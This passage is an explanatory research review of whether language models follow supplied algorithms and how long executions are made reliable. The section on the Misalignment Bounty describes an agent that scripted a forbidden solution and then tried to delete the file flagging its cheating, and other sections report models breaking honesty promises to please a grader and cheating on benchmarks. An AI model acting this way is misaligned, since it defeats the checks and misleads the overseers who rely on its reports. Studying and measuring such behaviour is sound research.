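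Puduppully and colleagues trained small transformers on computer-generated word problems and measured how often trace validity and answer correctness did not match. The software that generated each problem also recorded which quantities every step should use. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of these traces had no errors in form or arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. If two quantities both equal 21, for example, a step can use the wrong one and still produce the right number, so a checker that compares only values would accept it. The models had to work out the steps themselves, so the mistakes may be failures of planning as well as execution.

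The researchers then trained models on solutions that belonged to other problems. These models never wrote a valid trace, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar length, including nearly all those with up to four operations. At fifteen operations, their accuracy fell to about 20%, not much above the 15% a model would get by always answering zero. The network could evidently solve short problems internally despite writing unrelated text, but that text was little help on long problems.

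In another version, the researchers shuffled a tenth of the words in each training solution. No trace passed the check, but accuracy on the longest problems was 60.1%, about the same as the 58.0% for models trained on clean solutions. The shuffled text still contained most of the intermediate values, so the models may have used it as memory even though it was not a valid derivation. Puduppully and colleagues stress that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the network.

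Researchers have to change a trace to find out whether the answer depends on it. Zhu and colleagues did this by changing a carry in the middle of a multiplication.

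## Whether reasoning models follow a supplied procedure, 2025 and 2026

Someone who gives a model a procedure may only want the result, in which case any sound method will do. But someone testing the procedure for faults needs the model to run exactly that procedure. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, which could make them good at getting results but unreliable at following the method they are given.

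No published study seems to settle whether this happens with supplied algorithms. Related studies have changed the conditions of familiar problems, told models how to write their reasoning, named the algorithm to use, or forbidden a method. They show that reasoning models often depart from instructions, but few tested a procedure that specified every step.

### What a reward for the answer leaves out

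When training rewards only correct final answers, any method that reaches them earns the reward, so all that matters is how often it succeeds. If the model gets each step right with probability p and has a shortcut that works with probability q, following n steps earns more on average only when

p^n > q, which means n < ln(q) / ln(p)

The right-hand side is the model's horizon length at a success rate of q. With a step accuracy of 99.5% and a shortcut that works 90% of the time, the shortcut earns more reward on any procedure longer than 21 steps. With a step accuracy of 99.99%, that threshold rises to about 1,050 steps. The incentive to take the shortcut is therefore strongest for models that execute procedures badly. When both methods almost always work, they earn nearly the same reward, though a penalty for long responses would still favour the shortcut.

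The choice of training tasks also affects whether a model learns to follow a supplied procedure. If a procedure contains an unusual rule that makes the familiar shortcut give a wrong answer, rewarding the final answer trains the model to follow the rule. Ordinary mathematics problems rarely have this effect, because they state a goal and leave the method open.

This argument explains why substitution might benefit a model, but it doesn't show that models have learned to do it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for a related tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy the developers.

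To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of a model on artificial documents. The first copy's documents implied that the grader prefers one behaviour and the developers or users prefer another, and the second copy's documents implied the reverse. Any difference in how the copies behave shows whose preference has more influence.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to either keep a promise of honesty or break it to complete the task. A late version broke the promise in 87% of runs when the documents implied that the grader rewards completion, and in 9% when they implied that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

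Other tests concerned ways of writing the same program, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a Python "list comprehension". On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model chose the grader's preferred style more often as training went on. Choosing a style is close to choosing between two valid algorithms, but the model had learned the preferences from documents, not from an instruction in the prompt. Also, a grader that checks only answers favours no method, so a model trying to satisfy it would have no reason to either follow or avoid the user's procedure.

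### Familiar problems with a condition changed

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, May 2025) tested models on 164 altered versions of familiar problems. Of these, 84 were mathematics problems from the AIME competition and the MATH500 benchmark, and 80 were logic puzzles. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, and the question is how the population grows. A reasoning model interpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and worked out the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the well-known version.

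The researchers describe three ways in which models override a condition:

- In "interpretation overload", the model considers one reading after another instead of accepting the plain one.
- In "input distrust", it assumes that the user has made a typing or translation error. One prompt stated outright that the puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model took this for a typo.
- In "partial instruction attention", it uses only some of the instructions, typically the last or most prominent ones.

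A model that never noticed the changed condition has not overridden it, so Jang and colleagues scored only the runs that showed understanding:

score = correct runs that showed understanding / all runs that showed understanding

The table compares ordinary models with their reasoning counterparts. For Qwen3, Claude and Gemini, it compares the same model with thinking off and on.

| Models | Altered AIME, ordinary | Altered AIME, reasoning | Puzzles, ordinary | Puzzles, reasoning |
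|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 59.1% | 49.2% | 40.9% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.1% | 33.3% | 74.3% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.2% | 24.1% | 74.2% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.7% | 49.1% | 66.2% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.6% | 50.5% | 70.1% | 69.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.8% | 57.0% | 80.0% | 65.9% |

The reasoning models did worse in every row, but some of the gaps are unreliable. QwQ-32B scored ten points lower on the AIME problems, but each score has a margin of error of seven or eight points. Counting all runs shrinks the gap to about three points, 42.5% against 45.8%.

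The test of understanding may also favour ordinary models. GPT-4o-mini checked whether any step in the first 15 paragraphs of each response resembled the reference solution. This covers only the opening of a reasoning model's response, but an ordinary model's whole solution may fit into 15 paragraphs, which makes the check close to a test of whether the model solved the problem.

Some of the mathematics problems are faulty as well. Jang and colleagues print six of them with solutions, and three do not hold up:

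- One asks for all x such that (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The reference answer includes −1, which makes the denominator zero.
- Another asks for the least value of a + b when b can be any number above 1, so no least value exists.
- The third uses each digit from 1 to 9 once and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi) when the first six are consecutive. The reference answer is 1/36, but (2×3×5 − 1×4×6)/(7×8×9) is 1/84.

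A model that checked its work carefully could lose marks on such problems, so the AIME scores are weak evidence that reasoning models ignore conditions.

The puzzles are better evidence because most have an obvious answer. In one, a gardener has to measure three gallons and owns a three-gallon jug. Thinking nearly halved both Qwen3 models' puzzle scores but left Gemini's almost unchanged, so reasoning does not always make models override the conditions they are given.

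Thinking for too long does not fully explain the failures. Cutting Qwen3-32B's thinking off after 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 33.3% to 53.7%, but lowered its score on the original problems from 75.4% to 31.1%. OpenAI's o4-mini did better on the altered MATH500 problems with more thinking, scoring 53.5% at high effort and 39.1% at low effort. A reminder to follow the instructions as written helped Qwen3-32B without lowering its score on the original problems. The best of three such reminders raised its score on the altered AIME problems to 45.3%.

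Most of these problems change a fact and let the model choose the method. One example, which the researchers wrote to guide problem generation, is closer to a supplied procedure. It asks for the largest integer below (√7 + √5)⁶, with each square root rounded down first. Rounding gives 2 + 2 = 4, and 4⁶ = 4,096, so the answer is 4,095. A model that skips the rounding gets 13,535. Separate scores for problems like this one would have been useful, since they test whether a model carries out a step that the user added.

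### Instructions about the reasoning itself

To check a run, a user needs the model to record it in a usable form. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) paired 300 questions with instructions about form, such as a language, a word limit or a ban on commas, and applied the same instructions either to a model's reasoning or to its final answer. Six open-weight reasoning models complied in 57.3% of answers on average, but in only 15.6% of reasoning traces.

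The best of the six models, a thinking version of Qwen3-235B, complied in only 25.0% of its traces. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the language the prompt required, but none of the six wrote its reasoning in capitals or in JSON. Kwon and colleagues set each word limit at a length the model had stayed under in only a fifth of its ordinary runs, so a model unaffected by the instruction would still meet the limit about 20% of the time.

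*Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) tests a simpler instruction, to begin the reasoning with a set sentence. The two best models did so on slightly more than half of 198 questions. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B instead put the sentence at the start of their final answers, so they evidently processed the instruction but applied it to the wrong part of the response. This would be expected if training seldom requires models to control the form of their reasoning. Extra training on examples raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance in its reasoning from 11% to 27%.

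These failures are weak evidence about whether a model can follow an algorithm, since a model asked for capitals can add two numbers correctly in lower case. They do affect where a user should ask for a trace. A model is more likely to use the required format in its final answer, but by then it may already have solved the problem another way in its reasoning, so the trace could be a reconstruction.

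Thinking can also make the final answer less likely to follow instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that training on long chains of thought or with reinforcement learning often made models worse at following instructions in mathematics problems, especially when they wrote more. Simple measures restored some compliance but lowered mathematical performance. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a chain of thought lowered compliance in more than 20 models. Using a separate classifier to select which prompts needed reasoning reversed much of the loss.

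Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran the same Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, changing nothing else, on prompts with requirements that software can check. The average effect was small. Thinking lowered the share of prompts on which a model met every requirement by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. In the Hunyuan family, it raised the share for three models and did not change it for the fourth.

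The averages combined larger changes in opposite directions. On 10% to 20% of prompts, each Qwen3 model passed in one mode and failed in the other. Thinking raised compliance by 5.3 points on requirements that involve counting or coordinating parts of an answer. It lowered compliance by 8.5 points on requirements of exact form, where one stray comma can cause failure. Longer answers seem to account for part of that loss, which shrank to about two points among answers of similar length. Running an algorithm requires a lot of counting and coordination, so these results give some reason to expect thinking to help models run one.

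### Naming the algorithm

AlgBench comes closer to testing whether models follow a supplied procedure, because its prompts name the algorithm and forbid running code. Sun and colleagues scored the answers and had OpenAI's o3 classify the errors in wrong responses. One class covers departures from the requested method, including replacing an efficient algorithm with brute force, deriving the answer from a formula and refusing to carry out the steps.

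These categories describe substitution well, but they leave out every response with a correct final answer. A model that ignored the named algorithm and reached the right answer another way counts as correct. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often models follow the instruction.

One of its sample questions shows how easily this can happen. The model must use dynamic programming to count the ways to arrange eight students of different heights in rows of six, one and one, with the row of six in front. Heights must decrease from left to right in each row and from back to front in each column. If the rows line up on the left, the only possible arrangement has the tallest student at the back, the next tallest in the middle row and the other six in descending order in front. A model can find it without dynamic programming.

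Sun and colleagues found that in some wrong responses, the model designed a correct algorithm and then abandoned it. In their example, a model sets up a dynamic programming table, with the rule for filling it in and the starting values, then writes "Wait, maybe there is a better solution" and starts over. They call this a strategic over-shift and report that it was relatively common on problems that need dynamic programming and similar methods.

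This is direct evidence that a reasoning model can abandon a correct method that the user asked for. But the prompt only named the method, so the model had to work out the table and the rule itself. Its design could have been wrong, and it might have been more likely to continue if the user had supplied a complete procedure.

Sun and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning encourages models to keep their choice of tokens varied. Filling in a table leaves almost no choice, because it requires long stretches of brackets and numbers. Sun and colleagues found such predictable tokens close to words like "wait" and "but", where models change course. This fits their explanation, but a table consists largely of brackets and numbers, so these tokens would often appear near those words whatever made the model stop filling it in.

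*Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gave models strategies as hints and had an evaluator judge whether each solution used them. Correct solutions used more of the suggested strategies than wrong ones did. However, a strategy counted as used only if it contributed to a valid solution, so this relationship is partly a result of how use was measured. A model that tried to follow a hint but made a mistake could be scored the same as one that ignored it.

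### An agent that was told not to write a script

*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) collected examples of AI agents acting against their users' intentions. In one winning entry, an agent based on o3 had to solve the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. The prompt mentioned the Apple paper and required the agent to produce every move itself, with "no scripting or programming allowed". The agent could submit up to 25 moves at a time.

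The agent checked the starting position, then ran a recursive Python program that generated all 255 moves. The agent then tried to submit them all at once. The puzzle software detected the script, declared the game invalid and created a file to mark the cheating. A few steps later, the agent tried to delete that file.

The agent could have worked by hand within its limits, since the 255 moves fit into 11 submissions and it had 20 steps. The prompt somewhat encouraged the agent to save effort by mentioning limited time and computing power and telling it to avoid overthinking. The prompt did not supply an algorithm, and the agent chose a correct one but ran it in Python, so the run did not test the model's own ability to execute it.

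The case shows that such substitution can happen despite a clear ban, but not how often. The organisers picked nine winners from 295 submissions, and contributors could keep revising a prompt until the agent misbehaved. Turtayev and colleagues did not test variations of the prompts.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results on how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios from its Frontier Hazard Tracker. The rates were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan attributes much of the cheating to training that rewards a model for passing a check. The wide range of rates suggests that developers can largely prevent it.

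The rates also depend on the scenarios. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, gives agents difficult assignments and opportunities to finish them dishonestly. In October, IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported a cheating rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the lowest of any model at that time. The next lowest rate was 39%.

Both benchmarks concern shortcuts that a user would consider dishonest, such as looking up a hidden answer key. Sorting a list correctly with a different algorithm from the one in the prompt would not normally count as cheating, so a model with a cheating rate near zero might still replace a user's procedure whenever it can use a better one.

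### When another method is better

The kind of training that might encourage substitution has also let models execute procedures correctly over much longer runs, as in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task. A shortcut also offers less advantage when a model makes fewer mistakes, as the comparison of p^n with q shows.

Users would often welcome a better method than the one they supplied. *AlgoPilot* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses how to solve each problem before starting. It can reason in words, write a program or state the problem for a specialised solver, such as one for logical constraints or planning. With this system, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on 13 benchmarks rose from 38.4% to 72.9%, which was 11.7 points above the best result from prompting a large model. The system also provides trained guidance and runs external software, so the choice of method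 accounts for only part of the gain. Even so, a user who wants a delivery schedule has no reason to insist that a language model search for it in text.

Some users need the model to follow the procedure exactly. If a model returns a correctly sorted list for the faulty sorting program that La Malfa and colleagues used, it has done what the programmer meant, but someone looking for the bug needs to see the faulty output. A teacher checking a worked method or an official applying a prescribed formula also needs each step followed as written. These users should say that they want the method followed even if it is slow or gives a strange result, because a model may otherwise reasonably treat it as a suggestion.

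### A test of which algorithm a model runs

The most direct test would prescribe one of several valid algorithms and check which one the model ran. No published benchmark seems to do this. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025) comes close. It tells a model to solve logic puzzles with one of four strategies and reports that the model followed them without extra training. But a strategy such as making an assumption and following its consequences does not determine each step. Barman and colleagues prescribed the steps of addition and checked the states, but when the sequence of states is wrong, their test does not show what the model did instead.

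*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) infers the method a model used from the answer it gives. It uses puzzles with several valid solutions and compares the model's solution with the order in which a search procedure would find them. The models choose their own approach, so the study shows how they tend to solve the puzzles but doesn't test whether they follow a given procedure. The same idea would work with a prescribed method.

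Sorting would suit such a test because there are many sorting algorithms and software can generate every correct trace. The table shows the list 4, 3, 1, 2 after each swap under bubble sort, insertion sort and selection sort. Insertion sort takes each number in turn and moves it left, one place at a time, until no larger number is to its left. Selection sort finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it into the next position.

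| Swaps made | Bubble sort | Insertion sort | Selection sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 3 1 2 | 4 3 1 2 | 4 3 1 2 |
| 1 | 3 4 1 2 | 3 4 1 2 | 1 3 4 2 |
| 2 | 3 1 4 2 | 3 1 4 2 | 1 2 4 3 |
| 3 | 3 1 2 4 | 1 3 4 2 | 1 2 3 4 |
| 4 | 1 3 2 4 | 1 3 2 4 | |
| 5 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 | |

All three end with the same list, so the final answer does not show which algorithm was used. Bubble sort and insertion sort also always use the same number of swaps, because each swap of neighbours puts exactly one pair of numbers in the right order. Only the order of the swaps can differ, and for some lists, such as 3, 2, 1, the two logs are identical. The researchers would have to discard such lists and use longer random ones. A list of twelve different numbers takes 33 swaps on average with either algorithm.

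The prompt would define the prescribed algorithm completely and require the model to log each comparison and swap. For the comparisons, it could use the method from *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models*, in which the model subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign, which discourages guessing. Software would then compare the log with the correct trace of every algorithm. If the prompt prescribed bubble sort, a log that matches bubble sort for twenty swaps and then contains a wrong swap would indicate an execution failure, while a log that matches insertion sort throughout would indicate that the model had substituted another algorithm.

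The test should also give the model the same lists without prescribing an algorithm. A model that uses insertion sort by default will appear to follow the instruction whenever the prompt asks for insertion sort, so the useful measure is how much its behaviour changes with the instruction. Running each model with thinking on and off, as Senthil Kumar did, would isolate the effect of thinking. Testing versions saved during training, as Højmark and colleagues did, would show whether reinforcement learning makes substitution more common.

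A log could still be a reconstruction, and many companies do not show their models' full reasoning. The researchers could avoid both problems by asking for the list after a certain number of swaps instead of the sorted list. After three swaps, the example gives 3 1 2 4 with bubble sort, 1 3 4 2 with insertion sort and 1 2 3 4 with selection sort. The answer depends on the algorithm, so a model that sorts the list its own way gets it wrong. Training on such questions would also remove the incentive to substitute another algorithm, because only models that had worked out what the prescribed algorithm does would be rewarded for the final answer.

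## Making long execution reliable, 2025 and 2026

A model that gets 99% of its steps right will almost never finish a long program without a mistake. Researchers have tried three remedies. One is to split the run into single steps and vote on the answer to each, which catches mistakes that don't repeat. Another is to train models on records of real program runs, which makes mistakes rarer. The third is to have the model write code and let a conventional interpreter run it instead of the model.

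All three mainly address execution failures. If the instructions are ambiguous, the wrong reading may win the vote, and an interpreter will faithfully run a program the user did not intend. Voting also can't prevent substitution if most of the answers come from the same shortcut.

### A million moves, one call at a time

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that completed all of them correctly. MAKER calls a language model separately for each move, with a fresh context containing the rules of the puzzle, the previous move, the current position and the iterative method for an even number of disks. If the previous move did not involve disk 1, the model has to move disk 1 one peg clockwise (0 to 1, 1 to 2 or 2 to 0). Otherwise, it has to make the only legal move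 that does not involve disk 1. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and software copies both into the next prompt. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had also restarted Gemini from the current position every few moves, but without giving it a rule, and it still failed at about eight disks.

Since earlier answers never stay in the context, they can't cause new mistakes through self-conditioning, though a wrong position would still carry over.

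The prompt also contains a solution for three disks, in which disk 1 moves anticlockwise, as it must with an odd number of disks. A model that copied this example would have made every other move wrong. The model in the full run rarely made a wrong move, so it was following the written rule.

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured several models' error rates on samples of single moves. The rates barely changed as the number of disks grew, so moves in longer solutions are apparently no harder. This suggests that the collapse in Apple's experiment came from producing the whole solution in one answer. But Apple's prompt supplied a recursive algorithm, so the two experiments differ in more than the length of the answer.

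Small models without extended reasoning made about as few errors as reasoning models. Among the proprietary models, OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest error rate, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b would have been cheaper still, but Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini for the full run because OpenAI's service was more reliable than the one hosting gpt-oss-20b. Cognizant (2025), the company behind the research, says these two models offer the best reliability per dollar.

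MAKER needed at least three answers for each move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The shortest answer in the first round of voting had 256 tokens, so the run probably used at least 800 million output tokens. A list of the moves alone would take about 10.5 million tokens. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that choosing gpt-4.1-mini over the other proprietary models saved thousands of dollars.

### Voting until one answer leads

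For each move, the software keeps asking the model until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

To work out how often this picks the right answer, suppose there are only two possible answers and each vote is independently right with probability p. With k = 2, the votes might be right, wrong, right, right, which has probability p³(1 − p). Swapping right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer ahead by two and has probability (1 − p)³p. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))² times as likely as the second.

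Every possible sequence has a mirror image like this. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the ratio is always (p/(1 − p))^k. The chances of picking the right and the wrong answer must therefore have the same ratio, and since they add up to 1,

P(right) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For a task with s steps, the chance of making no mistake is P(right)^s. The table shows the results for a model that is right 99% of the time (p = 0.99). Each vote increases the right answer's lead by 2p − 1, or 0.98, on average, so reaching the lead of k needed for a decision takes about k/0.98 votes.

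| Lead required (k) | Wrong decisions | Horizon length at 50% | Chance of solving 20 disks | Votes per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 69 | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 6,794 | practically 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | about 673,000 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | about 67 million | 99% | 4.08 |

With k = 3, the system would make about one wrong decision in a million moves and would have a 34% chance of making none. Raising k to 4 makes wrong decisions 99 times rarer and takes a third more votes. A task 99 times as long would need a lead one vote larger for the same chance of success, so k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

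MAKER succeeded with k = 3 because its model was more than 99% accurate, with only about one in a thousand of its short answers wrong. At an error rate of exactly one in a thousand, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle with k = 3, but only 35% with k = 2.

Voting works much less well when each call covers many steps. If each answer contained 1,000 moves and the model had a 99% chance of getting each move right, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct. The software would typically have to collect tens of thousands of answers to get two correct ones that matched. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per call.

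### Errors that repeat

The formula assumes that a model which is wrong once will probably be right the next time. Suppose that in one position the model is right only 40% of the time. Voting then picks the right move 23% of the time with k = 3, and 1.7% of the time with k = 10. One such position among a million would hardly change the model's average accuracy, but with k = 3 it would cap the chance of a flawless run at 23%.

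Meyerson and colleagues tested for repeated errors by running gpt-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 moves. The model got no move wrong both times. This rules out errors that usually repeat, but a sample of this size could easily miss a few unusual positions among a million.

The full run did contain one. Move 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, though it shows this order only by example. Peg 2 held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on, with disk 2 on top, and the correct move was to put disk 2 on disk 13, which was alone on peg 1. In some answers, the model mistook disk 14, listed first, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it.

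The correct answer won partly by luck. The wrong answers all made the same move, but some wrote disk 13 at the start of peg 2's list and others at the end, so the software counted them as two different answers. If no other answer received votes, a lead of three after 18 votes means the correct answer had 8 to 10 votes and the two wrong ones shared the rest. If the software had compared only the moves, the wrong move might have won.

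Before counting answers, MAKER also discards as suspicious any that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one long answer, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2. It therefore found three legal moves when there should have been only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens.

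Rejecting long answers did little for average accuracy because they were rare, but it reduced repeated errors. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves in the whole run. They were both wrong on many more moves when the software accepted long answers and repaired formatting mistakes. Some shared errors were to be expected, since all votes on a move used the same prompt and little or no randomness in choosing tokens. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes to make errors less alike.

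### How much the surrounding code does

Ordinary code stores the position and the previous move, fills in the prompt, checks the format of the answers, counts the votes and determines when to continue. The model works out which of the two rules applies, finds the move and writes out the new position. MAKER therefore shows that a model can carry out a single step with extreme reliability if it gets everything it needs. Because no call handled more than one move, the experiment didn't test whether a model can keep track of a million-step run.

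The code checked that a move consisted of three whole numbers and that every disk from 1 to 20 appeared once in the new position, but it didn't check that the move was legal. A legality check would have rejected both wrong answers at move 10,241, since they put disk 13 on top of disk 2. If the code had also chosen the move and updated the position, the model would have had nothing to do. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program can solve the puzzle, but they wanted a task for testing long execution.

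They also tried having the model divide up the problem itself. It splits a multiplication into two simpler problems and a way to combine their results, and votes on each stage. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini correctly multiplied every test pair of five-digit numbers and about 95% of the six-digit pairs.

Checking each step is an alternative to voting, and it can catch an error that most of the votes share. *PRIME* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines a model that carries out the steps with one that checks them against the rules and one that decides when to go back. Average accuracy rose from 26.8% to 93.8% on 86 algorithmic tasks, and from 9% to 92% on simulations of Turing machines. Xu and colleagues credit repeated checking with most of the gain, but the system also uses reinforcement learning and structured prompts. A better prompt alone raised accuracy from 37.4% to 90.0% on the puzzle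 of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another.

### Training on execution traces

Voting leaves the model's own accuracy unchanged. To improve it, researchers have returned to the idea behind scratchpads and trained models on traces from a real interpreter. *CWM* describes Meta's Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way, for which Meta collected more than 120 million traced Python functions. The model learned to predict the values of the local variables and the next line to run at each step until the function returned.

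A strict trace looks very different from the text in which models usually reason. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) therefore had another model, Qwen3-32B, rewrite traces as explanations in ordinary English. The traces came from about 30 million functions and 35,000 solutions to programming contest problems. The researchers warned the model that the code might not do what its names suggest and told it to follow the trace. Such explanations could discourage models from relying on names instead of following the code, as GPT-4 seems to have done with a misleading variable name on CRUXEval. Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) also train on translated traces in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*.

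Meta's team and Maimon et al. each trained otherwise comparable models with and without the trace data. SWE-bench Verified, in the third row, tests whether a model can fix real bugs in software projects.

| Model | Test | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model, 8B version | CRUXEval, outputs | 44.6% | 73.9% |
| Code World Model, 8B version | CRUXEval, inputs | 45.8% | 51.5% |
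| Code World Model, 8B version | SWE-bench Verified | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | CRUXEval, outputs | 37.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRUXEval, outputs | 48.5% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after reinforcement learning | Contest programs, outputs | 57.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning | Contest programs, outputs | 75.7% | 79.7% |

The gains on output prediction are large, but they did not carry over to fixing software. They were much smaller in the last two rows, where both versions of each model were then trained to predict outputs with reinforcement learning. The tests differ, so the rows aren't directly comparable, but reinforcement learning that rewards correct outputs may provide much of the same benefit as traces.

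Rewriting the traces in English can also introduce errors. Maimon and colleagues kept an explanation if its final output matched the real one, so the steps could still be wrong. In one printed example, a program computes a list of running values that all equal 1. The explanation describes these values as "incrementally adding 1" but still gives the correct output. The explanations can also summarize a long loop instead of going through it, which teaches the model to skip steps.

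A strict trace avoids this, and software can check each line of it. Before reinforcement learning, Meta's model scored 87.3% on CRUXEval when it wrote a full trace and 83.3% when it reasoned in words. After reinforcement learning, it scored 87.7% with a full trace and 94.3% when reasoning in words. A user who wants a run that software can check may therefore have to accept lower accuracy.

*What I cannot execute, I do not understand* compares training models on different levels of detail about a program's execution, from the output alone to single lines and the smaller instructions Python translates them into. Models trained on traces clearly did better on CRUXEval than those trained to give the output directly. Eguchi, Oko and colleagues (2026) make the trace itself the chain of thought in *Transforming Language Models into Program Interpreters via Execution Trace Chain of Thought*. For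 a workshop paper on this approach, *Making LLMs Program Interpreters via Execution Trace Chain of Thought*, Eguchi and Akiba built PyTracify, a Python interpreter that writes a systematic trace as it runs. They trained a language model on many of these traces, and it did better than others of similar size on CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench.

Some groups hope that traces will improve reasoning in general. To that end, Chen, Li and colleagues turned program runs into 2.6 million step-by-step explanations (*Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025).

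### Unfamiliar programs and longer runs

Models trained on traces can predict the outputs of code from new sources with a modest loss of accuracy. Meta's model, writing full traces, predicted 94.4% of outputs correctly on held-out functions from its own collection and 88.0% on CRUXEval. Maimon and colleagues trained a version of the same model to predict the outputs of contest programs. It got about 89% right on new programs written by the two models that wrote its training programs, and 86.1% on programs written by Qwen3-32B, which wrote none of them.

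All of these programs were in Python, and training on Python traces puts Python's rules into the model's weights. This training might not help when a prompt defines an unfamiliar language, and it could make the model more likely to fall back on Python's rules. None of these experiments tested either possibility.

They also provide little evidence about long runs. CRUXEval's functions are short, and both Meta's team and Maimon and colleagues excluded contest traces with more than 10,000 recorded events. Making fewer errors per step should let a model execute more steps correctly, but neither group measured how many steps their models could carry out. Maimon and colleagues report that difficult operations, such as multiplying large numbers, remain the main weakness.

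### Models that test their own programs

A model that can predict what code does can look for mistakes in its own code without running it. Maimon and colleagues trained Meta's model to write a solution to a contest problem, simulate it on the sample inputs, and then either submit or fix it. In one example, the program had to represent a user who can press Backspace instead of typing a letter. The first solution did not allow Backspace when the text was empty. The model predicted that this solution would output "NO" where the sample answer was "YES", and used the mismatch to find the missing case.

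On one set of contest problems, the model solved 63.2% with simulated feedback and 65.3% with feedback from running the code on the sample inputs. A version trained only to write solutions solved 60.8%, so simulation produced about half the improvement that real execution did. On a second set, the scores were 62.3%, 63.8% and 61.0%, respectively.

The loop depends on accurate simulation. When Maimon and colleagues applied the same procedure to Qwen3-32B without special training, its scores fell by 10.6 and 20.1 points. The model had trouble predicting the outputs and did not use the feedback.

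Simulating code makes most sense when running it is difficult. Software may need particular libraries, a secure environment or files that aren't available, and some programs take hours. Maimon and colleagues cite a benchmark for machine-learning work on which runs can last nine hours. For a short, self-contained program, running it takes less compute and is more reliable than simulating it.

### Handing the program to an interpreter

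If the user's program is already in Python, the simplest solution is to run it. If it is in plain English, a model can translate it first. Xu and colleagues mention two established methods, program-aided language models and program-of-thoughts prompting, that leave calculation to outside software in this way. The Collatz procedure, for example, becomes:

```
def run_length(n):
    count = 0
    while n != 1:
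        if n % 2 == 0:
            n = n // 2
        else:
            n = 3 * n + 1
        count = count + 1
    return count
```

Python returns 16 for an input of 7, and it would return the same result every time. Barring faults in the computer or the interpreter, the only limits are time and memory. The model no longer executes the steps itself, so it can't get one wrong or switch to another procedure halfway through.

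The interpreter doesn't check whether the program is the one the user wanted. If the model starts the count at 1, Python returns 17. The question "How long is the run?" is still ambiguous, but the user can now see the model's choice in a single line and change it.

A translation can also contain mistakes that a few tests won't reveal. If the model writes n / 2 instead of n // 2, Python produces a decimal number instead of a whole one. The function still returns 16 for 7, but Python's decimal numbers have limited precision, so above about nine quadrillion the function can round n and continue from the wrong value. The interpreter runs the program as written, so it won't correct the mistake.

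The model must also pass in the right input and report the result correctly. Handing over the execution does not help if the model has chosen a bad method, as Khan and colleagues saw with GPT-4o on the River Crossing puzzle.

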